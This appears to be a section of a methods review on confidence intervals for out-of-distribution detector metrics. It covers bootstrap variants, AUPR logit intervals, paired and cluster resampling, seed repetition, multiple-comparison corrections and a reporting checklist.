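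The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap is meant to improve on the percentile method by using different percentiles of the resampled values. It corrects for bias if more or fewer than half of those values fall below the original estimate. The second correction, the acceleration, depends on how skewed the changes in the estimate are when each input is left out in turn. André and colleagues found that BCa had better coverage than the percentile method for AUROC on small test sets. But it failed badly for medians, and they warn that it can fail for any statistic that stays the same when one input is removed. This includes an AUROC of exactly 1.

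Boyd and colleagues found more worrying results for AUPR, with simulated coverage that tended to be below 95%. They drew scores from three pairs of known distributions (two normal, two beta and two overlapping uniform) with a prevalence of 10%. For each setting they simulated 10,000 test sets and computed stratified percentile intervals from 1,000 resamples. Coverage was worst on the smallest test sets, which had 200 inputs and only 20 positives, and approached 95% only as the sets grew.

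They suggest two reasons. First, with few positives, the usual estimates of AUPR are biased, mostly upwards. Second, a resample contains only about 63% of the original's distinct inputs, so it behaves like an even smaller test set and adds more bias. The bootstrap intervals were also slightly too narrow in some cases, perhaps because 20 positives are too few to represent the full range of scores.

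F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, has a similar problem. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at 10% prevalence with 30 to 100 inputs, or about 3 to 10 positives, percentile intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% rarely reached 90%. Adding pseudo-counts, small artificial counts that stabilise the estimate, improved coverage.

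Boyd and colleagues recommend two simple formulas instead. The first treats AUPR, θ, as a proportion measured on the n positives, with a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The second, the logit interval, is calculated for log(θ/(1 − θ)), with a standard error of 1/√(nθ(1 − θ)), and its endpoints are then converted back to AUPR. For an AUPR-Out of 0.80 with 100 OOD inputs, the first gives 0.72 to 0.88 and the second 0.71 to 0.87. Both had at least 95% coverage throughout the simulations. Unlike the first, the logit interval always stays between 0 and 1, and MedCalc uses it.

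The logit and bootstrap intervals can be very close on real scores. Lotfi and colleagues' brain-scan test has an AUPR-In of 31.36% with 155 ID scans as the positives. Their bootstrap interval is 24.76% to 38.47%, and the logit formula gives 24.6% to 39.1%.

Neither formula includes the number of negatives. This was harmless in the simulations, which had nine negatives for every positive, but it makes the formulas a poor choice after reweighting. If a tester has 1,000 OOD and 1,000 ID inputs and sets π to 1%, the result depends heavily on a few ID inputs, yet both formulas assume the false-alarm rates are known.

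A third option is to fit a model to the scores. Boyd and colleagues found that assuming normally distributed scores gave the wrong AUPR when they weren't normal. Sahiner, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-parametric estimation of the area under the precision-recall curve*, got better results by assuming only that some order-preserving transformation would make the scores of both groups normal. They conclude that the intervals from this method can be at least as accurate as the alternatives even when the scores themselves aren't normal. So the bootstrap isn't obviously the best choice for AUPR when positives are scarce. With a few dozen positives, it seems sensible to report the logit interval alongside the bootstrap interval, but with thousands, the choice should make little difference.

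### Perfect and nearly perfect scores

The bootstrap is least reliable for detectors that separate the test inputs almost perfectly. If one of 100 OOD inputs scores below some of the ID inputs, about 37% of resamples leave it out and have an AUROC of 1. The upper end of the interval is then 1, and the lower end depends on how often the resamples repeat that input.

If every OOD input scores higher than every ID input, every resample separates them perfectly too. The interval is 1 to 1, with a width of zero, whether the test has seven inputs or 70,000. André and colleagues call such intervals misleading because they hide the uncertainty about data that the tester hasn't seen. Lotfi and colleagues report an AUROC of 100% on all four of their far-OOD sets, the smallest of which has 400 images of the retina. (An interval can also look empty because of rounding. Bomatter and colleagues give one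 result as 0.999, with an interval from 0.999 to 0.999, where a fourth decimal would probably have shown a small width.)

The other methods don't help when the AUROC is 1. The Hanley–McNeil and DeLong standard errors are both zero, the logit of 1 is infinite, and BCa's acceleration is zero divided by zero because leaving out any one input doesn't change the AUROC.

A threshold fixed in advance on separate ID data can be used to put a lower limit on AUROC. Suppose it catches all 400 retina images and flags none of the 17,778 ID images. For zero errors in n trials, the exact binomial method gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n) on the error rate at 97.5% confidence. The detector's true miss rate is then at most 0.92%, and its false-alarm rate is at most 0.021%. An OOD input above the threshold always outranks an ID input below it, so AUROC is at least 0.9908 × 0.9998, or about 0.99. Both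 limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, provided that the images are independent draws. With three OOD and four ID inputs, a perfect result would show only that AUROC is at least 0.12.

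## Comparing detectors: what a bootstrap interval leaves out

Suppose two detectors score the same test images. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.83 and detector B has 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.02. Their separate 95% intervals, 0.79 to 0.87 and 0.76 to 0.84, overlap, but that doesn't show the detectors are equally good. If the test set happens to contain many easy OOD images, both AUROCs will probably be too high, and subtracting one from the other removes much of this shared error.

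The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Each variance is 0.02², or 0.0004. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is 0.00032 and the variance of the difference is 0.00016. The standard error is then about 0.013, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.005 to 0.055, which excludes zero. If the detectors had scored two unrelated sets of images, the covariance would be zero and the interval would run from −0.025 to 0.085.

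Whether two intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the AUROCs differ, even for unrelated sets. With these standard errors, the separate intervals overlap until the AUROCs differ by 0.078, but the interval for the difference already excludes zero once they differ by 0.056. It is safer to infer a difference from intervals that don't overlap. The standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard errors, so if two symmetric intervals of this kind don't overlap, the interval for the difference excludes zero.

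To bootstrap the difference, a tester draws one resample of the images, computes both AUROCs on it, and records A minus B. After many resamples, the percentiles of these differences give the interval, using the same percentile method as for a single AUROC. Drawing separate resamples for A and B would lose the covariance between their AUROCs. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses shared resamples to compare detectors of faulty reasoning in language models.

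DeLong's method can also compare detectors A and B on the same images. For each OOD image, the tester subtracts B's share of lower-scoring ID images from A's, and does the equivalent for each ID image. The variances of these two lists of differences go into the same formula as before. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) applies this test to several ways of running the same network on the same OOD images. For one network, averaging 20 runs with dropout made no significant difference to AUROC.

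### What stays fixed

Resampling images estimates how much the result would change with other images of the same kinds. It holds fixed the trained classifier, the fitted detector, the OOD classes and datasets, and the hospital or camera. Changing any of these can affect the result more than changing the images.

*TriScore* (2026) provides an example, with results for the same detectors on four ImageNet classifiers. These are the AUROCs on NINCO, in percent:

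| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 83.45 | 71.04 | 52.52 | 47.07 |
| Maximum softmax | 79.95 | 86.85 | 78.11 | 81.72 |
| Difference | +3.50 | −15.81 | −25.59 | −34.65 |

If we treat NINCO's images as independent, each ResNet-50 score has a margin of about 0.7 points, so the difference between two scores has a margin of at most 1.4. ASH's 3.5-point advantage over maximum softmax probability would therefore look secure. But every bootstrap resample would use only the ResNet-50's scores, so the interval couldn't show that ASH does much worse than maximum softmax probability on the other three networks.

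*Auditing the Judge* states that its bootstrap intervals apply only to the detectors as fitted. It reports variation between fits separately, with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.014 in AUROC across random initialisations. It argues that a single margin combining both kinds of variation would answer neither the question about the fitted detectors nor the one about variation between fits. Reporting them separately is sensible for someone choosing between two finished systems, who needs only the bootstrap interval, but a researcher who claims that one method is generally better also needs the variation between fits.

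### Resampling by class, patient or site

Images of one fungus, or scans of one patient, tend to get similar scores, so ten more images of the same fungus add less information than images of ten new species. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by drawing whole groups. For NINCO, a tester would draw 64 times with replacement from the 64 classes, including all of a class's images each time it comes up. The tester also needs to resample the ID images separately, by patient or site if they are grouped too.

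Several recent papers resample repeated measurements of an image as a group. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) sent each image to each generator three times and kept the repetitions together, because treating them as independent would have made the intervals too narrow. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) resamples source images within each target group, which keeps the group sizes constant. *SPARC* (2026) warns that the "paired" option in SciPy's bootstrap function keeps two lists of results aligned but doesn't group entries from the same image, so the tester has to supply the groups.

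In a hospital test, the patient is usually the smallest sensible unit to resample. If the same person provides an ID scan and an OOD scan, as can happen when MRI is ID and CT is OOD, each draw of that person should include both scans. If the claim is about new hospitals, the hospital is the unit, and a test with 5,000 scans from four hospitals has only four units. The bootstrap fails completely when there is only one unit. For example, the clear test frames in PhaKIR all come from a single operation, so every resample of operations would contain the same frames, and the bootstrap couldn't estimate how much operations differ.

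A simple formula shows how much grouping can matter. If each group has m images and any two images in a group have a correlation of r, the variance of a mean is larger than it would be for independent images by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

NINCO's 5,879 images average about 92 per class. With an assumed within-class correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 91 × 0.05, or about 5.5. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this, about 2.4, and the images carry as much information as about 1,060 independent ones.

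This calculation only approximates the effect on AUROC, which compares OOD images with ID images instead of averaging one list. The design effect applies most directly to the OOD part of DeLong's formula, where each OOD image contributes the share of ID images that score below it. For an AUROC of 0.80 on NINCO with 45,000 ID images, the margin would grow from 0.7 to about 1.6 points. The calculation also assumes classes of equal size and independent ID images.

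The correlation of 0.05 is also an assumption, and may well be too low, because some NINCO classes are much harder than others. Bitterwolf and colleagues pair several of the hardest classes with the ImageNet class each is most often mistaken for, which suggests that images of one class tend to cause the same error. At a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be 4.4 times as large as if the images were independent. Resampling classes avoids the need to assume a correlation.

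For a claim about only these 64 classes, a tester can keep the classes fixed and resample the images within each one. Resampling the classes suits a claim about other classes chosen in the same way, but such a claim is hard to justify for NINCO because Bitterwolf and colleagues deliberately picked varied and difficult classes.

### Three ways to repeat the experiment

Some researchers repeat parts of the experiment instead of only resampling the scores. The three practices here vary different things:

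| Practice | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lung-cancer study | Scans used to train and test the detector | Segmentation model, source datasets |
| DCV-ROOD | Training images, trained network, OOD test classes | Source datasets, network design |
| Paired seeds | Initialisation, order of training data, augmentation | Training and test sets |

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan give 95% intervals over 100 runs of their lung-cancer experiment. Each run uses a new split of the scans, and every detector gets the same random seeds. For the random forest on pulmonary embolism, the AUROC is 95.8%, with an interval from 92.6% to 98.5%. The intervals appear to describe the spread of single runs, not the uncertainty of their average. If this interval described the uncertainty of the average, the standard deviation across runs would be about 15 points, which is hardly possible for an AUROC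 so close to 100%.

The spread includes the effect of refitting the random forest, which an ordinary image bootstrap leaves out. But the runs reuse the same patients, and each run seems to test about 98 of the same 140 ID scans. A simple average over 98 scans drawn this way varies only about 55% as much as an average over 98 new scans would. The segmentation model that supplies the features also stays the same across runs.

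On scans of patients without COVID-19, the random forest that uses the network's features has an AUROC of 93.3% (89.9% to 96.0%). Its closest competitor, the same kind of forest with hand-designed measurements of a tumour's shape and texture, has an AUROC of 91.3% (87.1% to 94.4%). These intervals overlap, although the paper describes the first forest's intervals on the near-OOD data as not overlapping with those of the next best method. The overlap doesn't show that the two forests perform equally well. Since the runs have matched seeds, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan could subtract the two AUROCs in each run and report the spread of the differences.

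A forest trained without pulmonary embolism had an AUROC of 91.2%, which is below the lower end of the original interval. All 100 of the original runs had trained on examples of the disease, so their spread couldn't include the effect of testing on a disease that was absent from training.

DCV-ROOD varies the OOD classes. It builds on cross-validation, which divides the data into folds, then trains on all but one and tests on the remaining fold, until each fold has been the test fold. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* gives each ID fold the same mix of classes, so the network trains on every known class. It puts each OOD class entirely into one fold, so a method that trains on outliers never trains on the OOD classes in its test fold.

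When classes form a hierarchy, DCV-ROOD adds a step. It picks some OOD classes from every broader category and leaves the others as ID, because a test with only dogs as ID data and only birds as OOD data would be too easy. The ID folds also contain every subclass, because a network trained without Shih Tzus might flag one as OOD even though "dog" is a known class.

To check whether this gives reliable comparisons, the researchers tested eight detectors on 11 pairs of ID and OOD data, with and without training on outliers. Their reference was the average of 100 random splits. They then ran the cross-validation ten times and counted how often it found the same significant differences between detectors. The hit rate is the average number of runs, out of ten, that found a difference present in the reference. The error rate is the average number that found one absent from it. These are the results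 at a significance level of 0.05:

| Metric | Hit rate (out of 10) | Error rate (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs caught at 5% false alarms | 9.84 | 2.00 |
| AUROC | 9.24 | 0.86 |
| AUPR | 9.28 | 1.70 |

The error rate of 2.00 is less serious than it looks because half of it comes from one borderline pair of detectors, nearest-neighbour distance and Relation. The pair differed significantly in nine of the ten runs but only just missed the cutoff in the reference, with a p-value of 0.059.

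The hit rates suggest that ten runs of cross-validation can replace 100 random splits, which saves a lot of training. They don't show that the conclusions would hold on other data, because the reference uses the same datasets. The comparisons also rely mainly on the Mann–Whitney test, which treats two detectors' results as unrelated samples even though both detectors ran on the same folds. A paired test would use that information. The spread between folds also can't be turned directly into a confidence interval, because any two training sets share most of their images when there are many folds.

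The third practice is to repeat the training. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trains a baseline and a new version with the same random seed, subtracts their accuracies, and repeats this with other seeds. The paper is about classification accuracy, but the method is easy to apply to post-hoc detectors because two detectors can use the same trained classifier, so each seed gives one AUROC difference.

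Du accepts an improvement only if a BCa bootstrap interval for the average difference lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. The sign-flip test assumes that, without a real improvement, each seed's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The p-value is how often random signs would produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

With three seeds, no modification passed. On a set of news headlines, one modification raised accuracy by 1.03 points, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20, but the sign-flip p-value was 0.24. An ordinary t-test that ignored the pairing gave 0.003. Du presents this strictness as a useful guard against exaggerated claims.

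With only three seeds, however, even a 20-point improvement could not have been significant at the 0.05 level in this test. Three differences have only eight possible patterns of signs. Even if all three are positive, reversing every sign gives a result equally far from zero, so the exact p-value can't be lower than 2/8, or 0.25. (The reported 0.24 presumably comes from drawing the signs at random.) Du says that the method becomes less conservative with five or more seeds, but the lowest exact p-value with five is 2/32, or 0.0625, and it takes six to get below 0.05.

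The bootstrap interval has the opposite problem. An average of resampled differences always lies between the smallest and largest of the three observed differences. Three independent draws from a continuous distribution fall on both sides of its median only 75% of the time. If the distribution is symmetric, its median equals its mean, so an interval confined to the range of the draws contains the true difference at most 75% of the time, whatever its nominal confidence level.

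The experiments also give little evidence that the t-test was wrong. In the "no improvement" cases, both versions were identical and used the same seeds, so every difference was zero. A better control would compare two groups of runs that differ only in their seeds and count how often each test indicates an improvement.

### Many comparisons

Eight detectors make 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing every pair at the 0.05 level would still produce 1.4 significant differences on average. The 24 detectors in OpenMIBOOD make 276 pairs, which would produce about 14. Testing several metrics and datasets would add more.

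The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so 28 pairs lower it from 0.05 to 0.0018. In the DCV-ROOD reference, 19 pairs differ significantly at 0.05 in the share of OOD inputs caught. Only nine remain after the correction, and seven of those involve KLM, which is much weaker than the other detectors. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on until one exceeds its threshold, which keeps ten pairs.

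A researcher who proposes one new detector can cut the number of comparisons from 28 to seven by deciding in advance to compare it only with the seven others. Choosing the winner after seeing the results needs more care, because the highest score is probably partly due to chance. A useful check is to rank all the detectors in every shared resample and report how often each comes first. If the leader is first in only 40% of the resamples, the test set is too small to settle the order.

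### A few datasets can't represent every shift

A tester might try to go further and resample the datasets themselves. With the ResNet-50 in *TriScore*, ASH beats maximum softmax probability on all five OOD sets:

| OOD set | ASH's advantage in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 0.80 |
| NINCO | 3.50 |
| OpenImage-O | 8.40 |
| iNaturalist | 8.65 |
| Textures | 14.47 |

The average advantage is 7.2 points. Resampling the five differences gives a bootstrap interval of about 3 to 11, while a t-interval, which allows for the small number of datasets, is 0.6 to 13.7. With only the two near datasets, the bootstrap interval would run from one result to the other, 0.80 to 3.50.

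*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) faces the same difficulty in another field. It resamples five datasets and gets intervals that exclude zero, but warns that narrow intervals show only that the five datasets gave similar results, not that the sample is large. It relies more on whether the conclusion holds when each dataset is left out in turn. For ASH, the average advantage stays between 5.3 and 8.8 points whichever dataset is left out, so no single dataset is responsible for the result.

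Even a t-interval assumes that the datasets are a random sample from some population of shifts. Nobody drew these five at random, and there is no list of all possible shifts to draw from. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) makes a related point about training, that the outliers used to develop a detector may be distributed differently from those in an application. More images from the same five datasets wouldn't solve this. A sixth dataset with a different kind of shift would be more informative, but five or six results still can't support a 95% interval for a shift that nobody has tested.

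### What to report

A comparison of two detectors should include:

- the result and interval for each OOD dataset, before any average, and the rule used to weight the datasets
- the difference between the detectors, with an interval from shared resamples
- the resampling unit (image, class, patient or site), the number of units on the ID and OOD sides, and whether the tester resampled the two sides separately
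- the type of interval and the number of resamples
- the number of seeds and what each one changes, with the result for every seed
- the prevalence of OOD inputs in the test, and any other prevalence used for AUPR
- the number of detectors, metrics and datasets compared, and any correction for this

The detail about seeds matters because "seed" can refer to very different things. In Balachandran's check for leaked classes, the three seeds change only how the linear classifier's data are split, and the four main networks stay the same. The paper states this and describes its intervals as "within-design, not population-level".

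For the two detectors at the start of this section, a full statement might read: "On NINCO, A's AUROC was 3.0 points higher than B's (95% percentile interval 0.5 to 5.5). The interval came from 10,000 bootstrap resamples, with the 64 OOD classes and the 1,000 ID classes resampled separately and both detectors scored on the same resamples. Both detectors used the same trained ResNet-50. OOD images made up 11.6% of the test set."
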